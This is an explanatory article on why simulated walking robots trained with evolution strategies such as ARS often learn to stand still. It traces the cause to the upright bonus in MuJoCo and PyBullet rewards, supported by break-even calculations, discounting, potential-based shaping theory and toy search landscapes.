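# Why simulated walkers learn to stand still: upright bonuses under evolution strategies and policy gradients

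## Simulated walking tasks and the two ways of training on them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. Simulated walking robots are among its standard test problems. One of them, Humanoid, is a jointed figure with two arms and two legs that must walk forward as fast as possible without falling over. Its reward increases with forward speed and includes a constant 5 points for every time step in which the figure has not fallen. A trial lasts at most 1,000 steps. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) points out that a Humanoid that stands still for the whole trial therefore gets 5,000 points, minus a small penalty for effort, and slightly more if it falls forward at the very end. An earlier group of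 researchers had set 2,500 points as the threshold for success on this task.

Simulated walkers often receive a constant reward for staying upright, called the upright bonus, survival bonus, alive bonus or healthy reward. Some learn to collect it by standing still. Mania and colleagues trained robots with their own method, Augmented Random Search (ARS), and got some that stood still for a thousand steps. *Efficacy of Modern Neuro-Evolutionary Strategies for Continuous Control Optimization* (Pagliuca, Milano and Nolfi, 2019) reports similar behavior in a different simulator. One training method left most of the robots frozen in a pose, while another, given the same rewards, produced robots that were much better at walking.

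### The robots and their simulators

The robots exist only inside physics engines, programs that compute how jointed bodies move and collide. The most popular engine for these benchmarks is MuJoCo, short for Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact. Researchers usually use it through a library that packages each robot, its reward and its rules as an "environment". At each time step, the environment takes in a motor command and returns a reward and the robot's new sensor readings. OpenAI's Gym was the original library of this kind. The Farama Foundation maintains its successor, Gymnasium, which is designed to let many training algorithms run on many environments through a common interface (*Gymnasium*, 2024).

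Five robots recur in the experiments on standing still. Hopper is a single leg with a foot at the bottom and a torso on top, according to Farama Foundation's *Hopper* documentation. It moves in a vertical plane, so it can tip forwards or backwards but not sideways. Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* adds a second leg to the same design. HalfCheetah, a running animal in profile with one front leg and one back leg, also moves in a vertical plane. Ant has four legs and moves in three dimensions. It is 75 cm tall, according to Farama Foundation's *Ant* page. Humanoid is the hardest of the five to control, with 17 joints to drive.

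| Robot | Torques to set | Numbers sensed | What ends an episode early | Upright bonus in Gymnasium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3 | 11 | Torso sinks to 0.7 m, or tilts by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) | Yes |
| Walker2D | 6 | 17 | Torso height leaves the range 0.8 to 2 m, or tilt exceeds 1 radian (about 57 degrees) | Yes |
| HalfCheetah | 6 | 17 | Nothing | No |
| Ant | 8 | 105 | Torso height leaves the range 0.2 to 1 m | Yes |
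| Humanoid | 17 | 348 | Torso height leaves the range 1 to 2 m | Yes |

The only other conditions are some checks for numerical breakdown. Falling is therefore defined by torso height and, for two of the robots, tilt. The simulator has no test for whether the robot is walking.

The walkers mostly sense the angles and speeds of their joints and the height, tilt and velocity of their torso. Ant and Humanoid also sense the external forces on their body parts. By default, all five sense their forward speed but not their forward position. A time step lasts 0.008 seconds for Hopper and Walker2D, 0.015 for Humanoid, and 0.05 for HalfCheetah and Ant. The Humanoid that earns 5,000 points by standing does so over 15 seconds of simulated time.

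The maintainers have changed the rules over the years, so the version used matters. Mania and colleagues used the "v1" robots, which Gymnasium no longer includes. As of late 2026, Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* documentation recommends v5, with v4 still available for reproducing older results and v2 and v3 deprecated. Scores from v4 and v5 are not comparable for most of the robots. Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page still lists the upright bonus at 5 points a step. Version 5 fixed a bug that had given robots the bonus even on steps when they counted as fallen. With the default settings, a fall ends the trial, so the fix removes only one step's bonus and does not change the reward for standing.

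The other simulator is PyBullet, a Python package built on the open-source Bullet engine. MuJoCo used to require a paid licence, so OpenAI released Roboschool, a collection that included free versions of the MuJoCo robots, according to PyBullet's *OpenAI Roboschool using Bullet Physics*. DeepMind bought MuJoCo in 2021 and made it free the year after. OpenAI changed some of the robots when it copied them. It tuned Walker2D toward slower motion, made Ant heavier so that it would usually keep at least two feet on the ground, and penalized Humanoid for the energy it used. OpenAI (2017) has since archived the Roboschool code, but PyBullet includes the robots, and several of the most informative experiments on the upright bonus used them.

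PyBullet differs from Gymnasium in two ways that matter for standing still. Its robots have a target to walk toward, and the progress reward is based on their speed toward it. It also gives the upright bonus to all five robots, including HalfCheetah, even though a fall does not end HalfCheetah's trial. A motionless HalfCheetah can therefore collect a steady reward in PyBullet, while in Gymnasium it scores about zero.

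### Policies, returns and proxies

A policy is the function that turns the robot's sensor readings into motor commands. It is usually a neural network, but ARS uses a linear map, in which each torque is a weighted sum of the sensor readings. Training adjusts the policy's parameters, the numbers that define the function. Pagliuca and colleagues' networks had about 1,200 parameters for HalfCheetah and Walker2D and about 167,000 for Humanoid.

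An episode is one trial of the robot, and its horizon is the maximum number of steps it can last, which is 1,000 for all five robots. Termination is when the simulator ends an episode early because the robot has fallen. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Many methods instead use a discounted return, which multiplies each reward by γ^t, where t is the number of steps until the reward arrives and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Later rewards therefore count for less. *Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) used a γ of 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps away for less than 1%.

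The designer wants a robot that walks, but the algorithm optimises the return, which is therefore a proxy objective, meaning a quantity that stands in for the real goal. A return made up only of the progress reward would be a fairly close proxy for walking, since a robot can collect little of it while staying put. Designers usually add other terms to guide learning toward a goal that those terms do not themselves define. This practice is called reward shaping, and Reda and colleagues class the upright bonus as a critical instance of it. The distinction between goal and shaping is somewhat less clear for Humanoid, whose stated goal includes not falling over, but the task is still meant to produce a robot that walks.

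A local optimum is a policy that no small change improves, although a better policy exists. Standing still seems to be one. Most small changes to a policy that stands steadily will make the robot wobble or fall, which reduces the bonus it earns, while a working gait may require many coordinated changes. Mania and colleagues call their standing policies "likely local optima". "Likely" is appropriate because the search could have stopped there even if a small change would have improved the policy.

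### Why designers pay a robot for staying up

Pagliuca and colleagues remark that the progress reward could in principle be enough to teach a robot to walk, but an untrained biped falls almost at once. If only forward speed is rewarded, falling forwards is a quick way to collect some reward before hitting the ground. The upright bonus helps at this stage because a policy that keeps the robot up for thirty time steps scores better than one that manages twenty, even when neither can take a proper step yet.

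Some evidence suggests that an upright bonus can be necessary. Reda and colleagues trained PyBullet's Walker2D with TD3, which learns from stored experience to predict the return of each action and uses those predictions to improve a deterministic policy. Without an upright bonus, the trained robot tended to fall forwards. It balanced but never stepped when the bonus was too large. They tested this on only one robot with one algorithm, and they warn that other algorithms may respond differently.

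Gymnasium's documentation gives the size of the bonus but no reason for it. Mania and colleagues guess that the original designers added it to help train policies that choose their actions partly at random, since the randomness keeps the robot constantly moving. If they are right, the bonus was meant to help one family of methods and stayed in the benchmark when researchers began to test other families on it.

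Motion penalties, which apply to large torques, energy use or joints at their limits, mainly keep the movement economical and physically plausible. Without them, simulated robots can move in unrealistic ways. In one of Pagliuca and colleagues' experiments, Humanoids learned to press their joints past the limits for several steps and then reverse the motors, so that the simulator's own restoring force added to the push. The robots jumped forward and then fell. A penalty for pushing joints past their limits solved the problem. For new robots in Gymnasium, Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* recommends starting with the torque penalty at zero and raising it as needed, which fits the idea that this penalty helps more to refine a gait than to find one. A robot that hardly moves receives almost no motion penalty, so these terms also slightly favor standing still.

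### Guessing at parameters and guessing at actions

An evolution strategy (ES) searches by changing the policy's parameters. OpenAI's *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017) describes the procedure as "guess and check". The program makes, say, 100 copies of the current policy, each with small random changes to its parameters. It runs every copy in the simulator, adds up the rewards each one earned, moves the current policy toward the copies that scored well, and repeats. The update depends only on each copy's total reward, not on whether that reward came from walking or standing, or at which step. The program adds this parameter noise once, before the episode begins, so the policy itself can be deterministic, giving the same command whenever the sensor readings are the same. The two evolution strategies that matter most for the upright bonus are ARS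 and OpenAI-ES. Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI introduced OpenAI-ES in 2017 and showed that it can find a gait by training a MuJoCo humanoid to walk in ten minutes on 1,440 processor cores.

A policy-gradient method keeps the parameters fixed during an episode and varies the individual actions. The policy produces probabilities from which the program draws each motor command, so a robot that returns to the same posture will try slightly different movements there. This randomness is called action noise. After collecting a batch of experience, the method works out which actions led to good rewards and adjusts the network to make them more likely and the others less likely. The main example is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which also keeps each new policy close to the previous one so that learning stays stable. In Pagliuca and colleagues' experiments, PPO made an update every 2,048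 steps, or about two full-length episodes. OpenAI notes that early in training, policies of this kind often do little except jitter on the spot. Such a robot has to learn to balance despite its own random movements, and it cannot simply lock its joints in a safe pose until the episode ends. Pagliuca and colleagues also added action noise to their evolved policies, but very little, with a standard deviation of 0.01, whereas PPO adapted the size of its noise during training along with the rest of the policy.

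## How the reward terms add up, and when standing beats stumbling

Evolution strategies and policy gradients both learn from the rewards that the environment returns, so the size of each reward term matters to both. Gymnasium's formula is short. At every time step, according to Farama Foundation, Humanoid gets

reward = 5 + 1.25 × forward speed − 0.1 × (sum of squared torques) − contact cost

Speed is in metres per second. The contact cost is a very small penalty for hard impacts. The other robots use the same formula with different weights, but only Ant also has the contact cost.

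| Robot in Gymnasium v5 | Upright bonus | Weight on speed | Weight on squared torques | Speed at which progress matches the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 1 m/s |
| Walker2D | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 1 m/s |
| HalfCheetah | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | (no bonus) |
| Ant | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 m/s |
| Humanoid | 5 | 1.25 | 0.1 | 4 m/s |

A Humanoid has to run at 4 metres per second before its progress reward matches the upright bonus it gets for not falling. At 1.2 metres per second, an ordinary human walking pace, the progress reward is 1.5 points a step and the upright bonus makes up 77% of the two combined.

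The motion cost barely reduces what a Humanoid earns by standing. Torques range from −0.4 to 0.4 at each of its 17 joints, and applying the maximum at every joint subtracts only 0.27 points a step. A Humanoid that stood like that for a whole episode would still collect about 4,700 points. The motion cost matters more for Ant because Gymnasium gives its squared torques a weight of 0.5. Choosing the torques for Ant's eight joints uniformly at random from the allowed range of −1 to 1 would subtract an average of 1.33 points a step, which is more than the bonus.

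PyBullet's formula has six terms. Pagliuca and colleagues list them with their weights:

| Term in PyBullet | What it measures | Weight for Humanoid | Weight for the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress reward | Speed toward the target | 1 | 1 |
| Upright bonus | Constant while the robot is up | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Electricity cost | Motor command times joint speed, averaged over the joints | −8.5 | −2.0 |
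| Stall cost | Squared motor command, averaged over the joints | −0.425 | −0.1 |
| Joint-limit cost | Number of joints at their limits | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Fall cost | Failure to stay upright | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The electricity cost is zero for a robot whose joints do not move, however hard its motors push. The stall cost still applies, but it is small. A Walker2D that holds a pose with every motor at half strength loses 0.025 points a step and keeps 0.975, or about 975 over a full episode. When a robot moves, the electricity cost cancels the whole upright bonus once the average product of motor command and joint speed reaches 0.5 for the four robots with the smaller electricity weight, or 0.24 for Humanoid. A clumsy gait that thrashes the joints can therefore earn less per step than a frozen pose, even while moving toward the target.

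### The break-even point

Suppose that a robot can either stand still for the whole episode or walk until it falls. Let b be the upright bonus and H the horizon. Let v be the progress reward per step, minus whatever walking costs in motion penalties beyond what standing costs. To keep the algebra simple, take v as constant and ignore the small cost of holding a pose. The two returns are then:

- standing for H steps: H·b
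- walking for T steps and then falling: T·(b + v)

Walking has the higher return only if

T > H·b / (b + v)

With a bonus of 1, a net progress reward of 1.5 and a horizon of 1,000, the break-even point is 1,000 / 2.5, or 400 steps. For Gymnasium's Walker2D, this means walking about 4.8 metres in 3.2 seconds without falling. With a bonus of 5 and the same progress reward, the break-even point rises to 5,000 / 6.5, or about 769 steps. A Humanoid walking at 1.2 metres per second would have to stay up for 11.5 seconds and cover almost 14 metres to earn as much as one that stood still throughout. PyBullet's 1-point penalty for falling raises the first break-even point only from 400 to 400.4 steps.

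A walker that never falls gets H·(b + v), which is more than H·b whenever v is positive. Standing still is therefore not the global optimum under these weights, as long as some stable gait earns more in progress reward than it loses in extra motion cost. Such gaits exist for Gymnasium's Humanoid, since the best policies that Mania and colleagues trained averaged over 11,500 points, more than twice the return for standing. The upright bonus can supply at most 5,000 of those points, so the robots must have averaged at least 5.2 metres per second.

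A policy that walks but soon falls can earn less than one that stands still. With a bonus of 1, a policy that improves from walking 100 steps before it falls to walking 300 triples its return from 250 to 750, but a policy that stands still already earns 1,000. A search that starts from a stumbling policy could still reach a good gait, since each extra step raises the return, but one that has already found standing would first have to accept a large drop in return. Mania and colleagues likewise say that the bonus discourages the search from trying policies that fall early, although it needs to try them to discover walking.

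Real walkers do not fall at a fixed step. If a walking robot instead has the same probability p of falling at each step, its expected number of steps within the horizon is (1 − (1 − p)^H) / p, which replaces T. With a bonus of 1, walking beats standing if the robot falls less often than about once in 450 steps. With a bonus of 5, the threshold is about once in 1,800 steps, a rate at which the robot finishes roughly 58% of its episodes without a fall.

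### The same comparison with discounting

ARS and OpenAI-ES score a policy by its total return. PPO, TD3 and many other methods use discounted returns, usually with a discount factor γ of about 0.99. In the MushroomRL library, for example, Hopper defaults to a discount factor of 0.99, a horizon of 1,000 and an upright bonus of 1 (*Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.hopper*).

Discounting shrinks the reward for standing because most of that reward arrives late. A reward of b at every step for T steps has a discounted sum of b·(1 − γ^T) / (1 − γ). Over 1,000 steps with γ at 0.99, this is almost exactly 100·b. Setting the two discounted returns equal, and treating γ^H as zero, gives

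γ^T = v / (b + v), or T = ln(1 + b/v) / −ln γ

With a net progress reward of 1.5 per step, discounting lowers the number of steps a walker must stay upright to match the reward for standing still. The number falls from 400 to about 51 with an upright bonus of 1, and from 769 to about 146 with a bonus of 5. If the walker has the same probability p of falling at every step, walking earns more than standing when p is below (v/b)·(1 − γ)/γ, where v is the net progress reward, b is the upright bonus and γ is the discount factor.

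| Walking beats standing if the robot... | Bonus 1, total return | Bonus 1, discounted | Bonus 5, total return | Bonus 5, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| falls at a fixed step later than | 400 | 51 | 769 | 146 |
| at constant risk, falls less than once in | 450 steps | 66 steps | 1,800 steps | 330 steps |

These figures are illustrative calculations that assume a constant speed from the first step, and no experiment has measured them. They show that the two groups of methods optimise different objectives even when the simulator and the reward function are identical. With a bonus of 1, a robot that walks for 100 steps and then falls earns a total return of 250, a quarter of what standing earns. Its discounted return is about 158, against 100 for standing. Standing should therefore score higher under an evolution strategy that maximises the total return, and walking then falling should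 score higher under a method that maximises the discounted return.

Even with discounting, a large enough bonus raises the break-even point again. Reda and colleagues tried bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 in their discounted Walker2D experiment. Policies trained with a bonus of 1 did best by a wide margin when scored without the bonus, while the robot trained with a bonus of 5 only balanced. The arithmetic predicts the direction of this effect but not the size of bonus at which walking gives way to balancing, which also depends on how easily the method finds a gait that lasts 50 or 150 steps.

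### Why it matters that a fall ends the episode

A constant bonus of b per step can change the ranking of policies only if some policies collect it for longer than others. In most of these benchmarks they do, because a fall ends the episode, so the bonus in effect rewards longer episodes. If every episode instead lasted exactly 1,000 steps and the environment gave the bonus at every step, whether the robot was up or down, each policy's return would rise by 1,000·b and the ranking would stay the same.

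The environment could also withhold the bonus from a fallen robot and let the episode continue. Gymnasium's v5 robot environments do this if the user turns termination off. The bonus then rewards posture directly, and falling loses the robot less reward because it can still crawl forward or get up again. Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah* has neither a bonus nor a termination rule, so a fall only reduces the reward it earns for moving forward.

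The upright bonus is equivalent to a penalty for falling early. Giving a policy b points for each of T steps is the same as giving it the full H·b at the start and, when the robot falls, subtracting b for each remaining step. Every policy starts with the same H·b, so that amount doesn't affect their ranking. That leaves a penalty of b·(H − T) for falling at step T. A robot that falls almost immediately loses nearly 1,000 points with a bonus of 1, and nearly 5,000 with a bonus of 5. PyBullet's explicit penalty for falling, 1 point, is negligible by comparison.

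With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the hidden penalty for an early fall is b / (1 − γ), which is 100 points for a bonus of 1 and 500 for a bonus of 5. An early fall loses about ten times as much under the total return, which is why the break-even points in the table are so far apart. Designers can also penalize falls explicitly. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to run with PPO and a discount factor of 0.99. Their basic reward had no upright bonus, but it subtracted 100 points when the robot tipped too far or otherwise ended its episode. By the formula above, that penalty is equivalent to a bonus of 1 point a step, and the robot could earn up to 10 points a step for matching the commanded speed.

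Ending the episode at a fall discourages falling when every further step would bring a positive reward, but encourages it when every further step would bring a negative one, because a fallen robot neither gains nor loses any more points. Suppose an untrained robot without an upright bonus makes no headway and loses 0.5 points a step in motion penalties. If it lasts 1,000 steps, it scores −500. If it falls after 10, it scores −5, or −6 with an extra 1-point penalty for the fall. Training would then push the policy toward quicker falls.

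An upright bonus prevents this if it is larger than the typical net loss per step. The default bonus is not always large enough. The random Ant described above loses 1.33 points a step to its torques and gains only 1 from the bonus. Until such a robot moves forward or learns to use less torque, every extra step lowers its return. A larger bonus would solve that problem but also raise the break-even point for walking.

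The time limit complicates matters for methods that learn to predict returns. These methods usually train on a target of the form

target = reward + γ × (predicted return from the next state)

and drop the second part when the episode has ended. This is correct after a fall. It is misleading at step 1,000, when the robot may be perfectly well balanced and only the clock has run out. With a bonus of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, standing has a value of about 100. If the method treats the time limit as a real ending, the last step of standing has a target of 1. The robots do not sense the clock, so the same posture would get both targets.

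Reda and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the second part at the time limit and dropping it only after a true termination, which they call infinite bootstrapping. In their experiments, this considerably improved TD3's results, especially on Ant and HalfCheetah, whose episodes most often reach the limit. With this change, the method also computes the value of standing as though the robot could keep collecting the bonus forever.

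### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Designers who add a reward for guidance would like to know that it will not change which policy is best. The standard result on this question comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They considered a shaping reward F added to the original reward R. The designer first assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s. In a walking task, the state is the configuration and motion of the robot. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, the shaping reward is

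F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The robot gains extra reward when it moves to a state with higher potential and loses it when it moves back. According to the theorem, this extra reward does not change which policies are optimal.

Potentials prevent an agent from collecting reward by repeating a loop. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for reaching a goal. If a designer adds 3 points for every move in the right direction, a move forward earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the rider gains a point each time it repeats the pair. With no discounting, repeating the pair forever earns more than reaching the goal. If the 3 points come from a potential, the return move takes them away, and the round trip loses 2 points, as it did before the shaping. Klassen also quotes a real case from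 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving toward a goal without penalising it for driving away. It drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

The proof takes only a few lines. Let Q(s, a) be the best discounted return that any policy can achieve after taking action a in state s. Q satisfies the Bellman equation, which breaks a return into the next reward and everything after it:

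Q(s, a) = expected value of [ R + γ·max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here the maximum is over the next action a′. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and add and subtract γ·Φ(s′) inside the brackets. This gives

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = expected value of [ R + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ·max( Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

The first three terms in the brackets are the original reward plus the shaping reward, so the line is the Bellman equation for the shaped task, with Q − Φ in place of Q. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), and the best action stays the best. When γ is 1, the proof also requires that every policy eventually reach a final state and that the potential of that state be zero. Klassen adds that the same identity holds for every policy, so shaping preserves near-optimal policies too.

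The upright bonus does not have this form. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a related mistake, in which a designer adds a reward for balancing to a bicycle that is supposed to reach a distant goal. The balancing rewards can add up to more than the goal is worth, and the bicycle may circle forever if turning toward the goal is risky. According to the slides, a safe shaping reward in the undiscounted case has to sum to zero around any loop of states. Standing still is the shortest such loop, so a robot that remains in the same state should get Φ(s) − Φ(s) = 0, but the upright bonus gives it b at every step.

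With discounting, the bonus nearly qualifies as potential-based shaping. If every upright state has a potential of −b / (1 − γ), a step from one upright state to another earns exactly b, like the real bonus. But the potential has to return to zero when the episode ends, so a robot that falls must receive b / (1 − γ). With a bonus of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, it would get 1 point for each upright step and 100 points for falling over. That final reward would cancel the hidden penalty for falling and leave the ranking of policies unchanged, but the benchmarks never give it. If the method maximises the total return instead, the missing reward is b for every step left before the horizon.

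Ng and colleagues also proved that the potential form is necessary, meaning that any other kind of shaping reward changes the best policy in at least one task. The best policy need not change in every task, and a stable, fast gait still beats standing in all the examples above. But the bonus can change which gait is better. Suppose a fast gait earns 3 points of progress a step and falls after 600 steps, while a slow one earns 1.5 and lasts the full 1,000 steps. Without a bonus, the fast gait wins by 1,800 to 1,500. With a bonus of 1 per step, the slow gait wins by 2,500 to 2,400. Some designers would be happy with that result because they want a robot that does not fall over, but then the bonus has become part of the goal.

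Potential-based shaping would also be of little use to an evolution strategy. Over an episode, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel, leaving only the starting potential if the final potential is zero. The robots always start in nearly the same posture, so shaping changes every policy's score by almost the same amount, and a method that uses only whole-episode scores learns nothing from that change. A method that learns from individual steps can benefit, because shaping provides feedback on a good or bad action as soon as the robot takes it. In the ideal case that Klassen describes, the potential equals the best achievable return from each state, so the immediate reward alone is enough to identify the best action.

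## How evolution strategies get stuck standing

An evolution strategy can settle on standing still even when walking would earn more, because each update depends on the scores of slightly altered copies of the current policy. If the robot already stands, most of the copies either stand too or fall over, and the update moves the policy away from the ones that fell.

### The update, step by step

Let θ be the list of a policy's parameters and F(θ) the total return that the policy earns in one episode. The method that OpenAI introduced repeats four steps:

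1. Draw n lists of random numbers, ε₁ to εₙ, each as long as θ, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Make n copies of the policy with the parameters θ + σ·εᵢ. The noise width σ is a fixed setting that determines how far the copies stray from the original.
3. Run each copy for one episode and add up its rewards to get its return, Fᵢ.
4. Multiply each perturbation by the return it earned, add up the results, and move θ a short way in that direction:

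new θ = θ + α · (1 / nσ) · Σ Fᵢ·εᵢ

Here α is the step size. To make the update less noisy, OpenAI draws the perturbations in mirrored pairs, so every copy at θ + σε has a partner at θ − σε. Each pair contributes the difference between its two returns, multiplied by ε. The upright bonus therefore affects that contribution only when one copy stays up longer than the other.

Suppose the current policy stands for all 1,000 steps and earns an upright bonus of 1 per step. A small perturbation usually leaves both copies standing, so both score about 1,000 and the pair contributes almost nothing to the update. If one copy instead walks for 100 steps and falls, it earns 250, as in the earlier example with a net progress reward of 1.5 per step. That is 750 less than the standing copy, so the update moves away from the perturbation that produced walking. Because the update uses only each copy's total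 reward, it can't reinforce the first steps separately from the fall. The update moves toward walking only when a copy already walks well enough to score more than standing.

ARS uses almost the same rule. Mania and colleagues write M for the matrix that turns sensor readings into torques, δ for a perturbation of it, ν for the noise width and r for the return of one episode:

new M = M + α / (b·σ_R) · Σ [ r(M + νδₖ) − r(M − νδₖ) ]·δₖ

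The sum runs over b perturbations, and σ_R is the standard deviation of the 2b returns. Mania and colleagues divide by σ_R because it grows during training. Once a Humanoid has a good gait, a perturbation can make it fall early and lose thousands of points. They found that without the division, the steps at iteration 300 would be a thousand times larger than at the start.

Dividing by the spread changes the length of the step but not its direction. When every copy in the population stands, the spread is tiny, so the division magnifies the remaining differences, which come mostly from the motion cost and small movements of the body. The search may then keep taking steps of ordinary size that mainly refine the standing pose.

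Some versions of ARS also rank the pairs by the better of their two returns and use only the best ones. This could help a search leave a standing pose, but only if some copy already walks. That copy's pair would then go to the top, and pairs that merely stood could drop out. In their Humanoid tests over 100 random seeds, Mania and colleagues used a version that keeps every pair.

OpenAI-ES also replaces the returns with their ranks, so the update depends on the order of the copies and not on how many points separate them. It passes the result to Adam, a standard optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients and scales the step for each parameter separately. It also applies weight decay, which shrinks the parameters a little at every update, because noise of a fixed width has little effect on parameters that have grown very large. Pagliuca and colleagues found weight decay essential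 for some robots. Without it, the average return on PyBullet's Ant fell from about 1,420 to 46. Mania and colleagues object that ranks and Adam both change the direction of the update, which makes it hard to tell what objective OpenAI-ES optimises.

### The smoothed return

Without those additions, the answer is known exactly. The basic update follows the gradient of a smoothed return, which is the average return of all the copies that the noise could produce:

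J(θ) = expected value of F(θ + σε)

gradient of J = (1/σ) · expected value of [ F(θ + σε)·ε ]

The second line follows from the first. Changing θ changes the probability of drawing a copy with parameters z, but not the return F(z) that the copy earns. For a normal distribution, the derivative of the logarithm of that probability with respect to θ is (z − θ)/σ², which equals ε/σ. Averaging F multiplied by this quantity gives the gradient of J, and the sum in the update estimates that average from n samples. The calculation never differentiates F, so it still works when a tiny parameter change turns a steady stance into a fall.

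OpenAI describes the smoothed return as a Gaussian-blurred version of the original. Blurring can remove small bumps, but it can also move the best point. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) showed this on an artificial two-parameter landscape, a hill with its summit cut out and set to zero. With wide noise, the evolution strategy moved its central policy into the hole because the copies around it scored well on the surrounding slopes, even though the central policy itself scored zero. Evolution strategies maximise the average score of these copies, and that average is quite high when every copy stands and standing earns 1,000 points.

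### A landscape with one parameter

A toy robot whose policy has a single parameter, x, illustrates the effect of the noise width. When x is below 0.2, the robot stands for the whole episode and earns 1,000. Between 0.2 and 0.8, it walks for 100 steps, falls, and earns 250. Above 0.8, it walks for the whole episode and earns 2,500. These returns fit a bonus of 1 and a net progress reward of 1.5 per step, but the boundaries are invented.

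The return drops by 750 at the first boundary and rises by 2,250 at the second. The slope of the smoothed return at a policy θ is therefore

slope = [ −750·φ((0.2 − θ)/σ) + 2,250·φ((0.8 − θ)/σ) ] / σ

where φ is the bell curve of the standard normal distribution. Each boundary counts in proportion to how often copies land near it. For a search that starts at θ = 0, where the robot stands, the results are:

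| Noise width σ | Copies that stand | Copies that fall early | Copies that walk | Slope at θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97.7% | 2.3% | practically none | −405 |
| 0.5 | 65.5% | 29.0% | 5.5% | −53 |
| 0.6 | 63.1% | 27.8% | 9.1% | +143 |

A negative slope moves the policy away from walking. With a width of 0.1, the copies reach the drop in reward but not the rise beyond it, so updates move the policy back until nearly every copy stands and the slope approaches zero. With a width of 0.5, one copy in eighteen walks and earns two and a half times as much as a stander, but the losses from the fallen copies outweigh the gains. The slope becomes positive at a width of about 0.52.

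Without the upright bonus, the returns for standing, stumbling and walking become 0, 150 and 1,500. The return now rises at both boundaries, so the slope is positive from every starting point and at every noise width. At θ = 0, it is already about +81 with a width of 0.1. With a bonus of 5, the returns are 5,000, 650 and 6,500, and the noise would have to be about 1.0 wide to make the slope positive, roughly twice as wide as with a bonus of 1. Walking still scores best in all three cases. The bonus changes only whether stumbling scores better or worse than standing, and that decides which way the search goes.

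A robot that starts out taking steps can still end up standing still. With a noise width of 0.1 and an upright bonus of 1, a policy at 0.4 takes some steps and then falls. The slope there is about −402, so the search moves the policy back to standing. Only policies above about 0.48 move toward walking.

Replacing returns with ranks can make this worse. OpenAI found that ranks made its method less likely to fall into local optima early in training, because they limit the influence of outliers. Early on, almost every copy may fall within a few dozen steps, and without ranks, one that stands for a thousand would dominate the update. But once most copies stand, the outliers are the few that walk, and ranks shrink their lead too. In the toy landscape, if tied copies share their average rank, using ranks turns the positive slope at a noise width of 0.6 negative. The noise has to be about 0.7 wide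 before the search moves toward walking.

Wider noise does not solve the problem if small parameter changes break the gait. Suppose the robot walks only when x is between 0.8 and 1.0 and falls early again above that. With a noise width of 0.6, most copies sampled around the middle of this range miss it, so the smoothed return there is about 640, compared with 1,000 for standing well away from the drop. With a width of 0.1, the smoothed return there is about 1,790, so a search that began there would keep the gait. But from θ = 0 the slope is negative at every noise width, and the search never finds the gait.

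Lehman and colleagues ran an evolution strategy on two-parameter landscapes with similar features. On one, a band where every policy scored zero interrupted a smooth climb. The search crossed the band with noise of width 0.18 because some copies landed on the far side, but it got stuck with narrower noise. When nothing better lay beyond the band, the search with wide noise stayed where it was. Ordinary gradient climbing could also cross with enough momentum, which keeps each step moving partly in the direction of earlier steps, but it entered the zero-scoring band just as readily when nothing better lay beyond it. On another landscape, the good policies lay along a narrowing path, and wide noise stopped the search from advancing.

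Real policies have thousands of parameters, so none of these widths carries over to a Humanoid. OpenAI used noise of width 0.02 for that robot, a value it chose for performance. Some evidence suggests that gaits differ in how well they tolerate parameter changes. Lehman and colleagues took Humanoid policies that scored about 6,000 and added random noise of width 0.02 to their parameters. Policies from the evolution strategy kept significantly more of their score than policies from a genetic algorithm or from TRPO, a policy-gradient method that preceded PPO. An evolution strategy therefore tends to end at gaits that survive small changes. Standing may also survive such changes better than most gaits, which would make it a broad local optimum as well as a high-reward one, but these experiments did not measure standing policies.

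### Reports of robots that stood still

The best-known case is the standing robots that Mania and colleagues got from ARS. Their explanation, that the bonus steers the search away from policies that fall early, fits the toy landscape. They subtracted the bonus during training and restored it when they scored the finished policies. They explained this choice only briefly and did not measure training with the bonus against training without it, so their account shows that ARS can get stuck standing but not how often.

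Because of the bonus, Mania and colleagues also used a stricter test of success. Another group had counted a Humanoid as successful at 5,280 points. A robot earns nearly 5,000 of these by standing, and could earn the other 280 by moving forward less than 3.4 metres in 15 seconds. Mania and colleagues required 6,000 points, as OpenAI had. To reach that score, a robot that stays up for the whole episode has to cover at least 12 metres.

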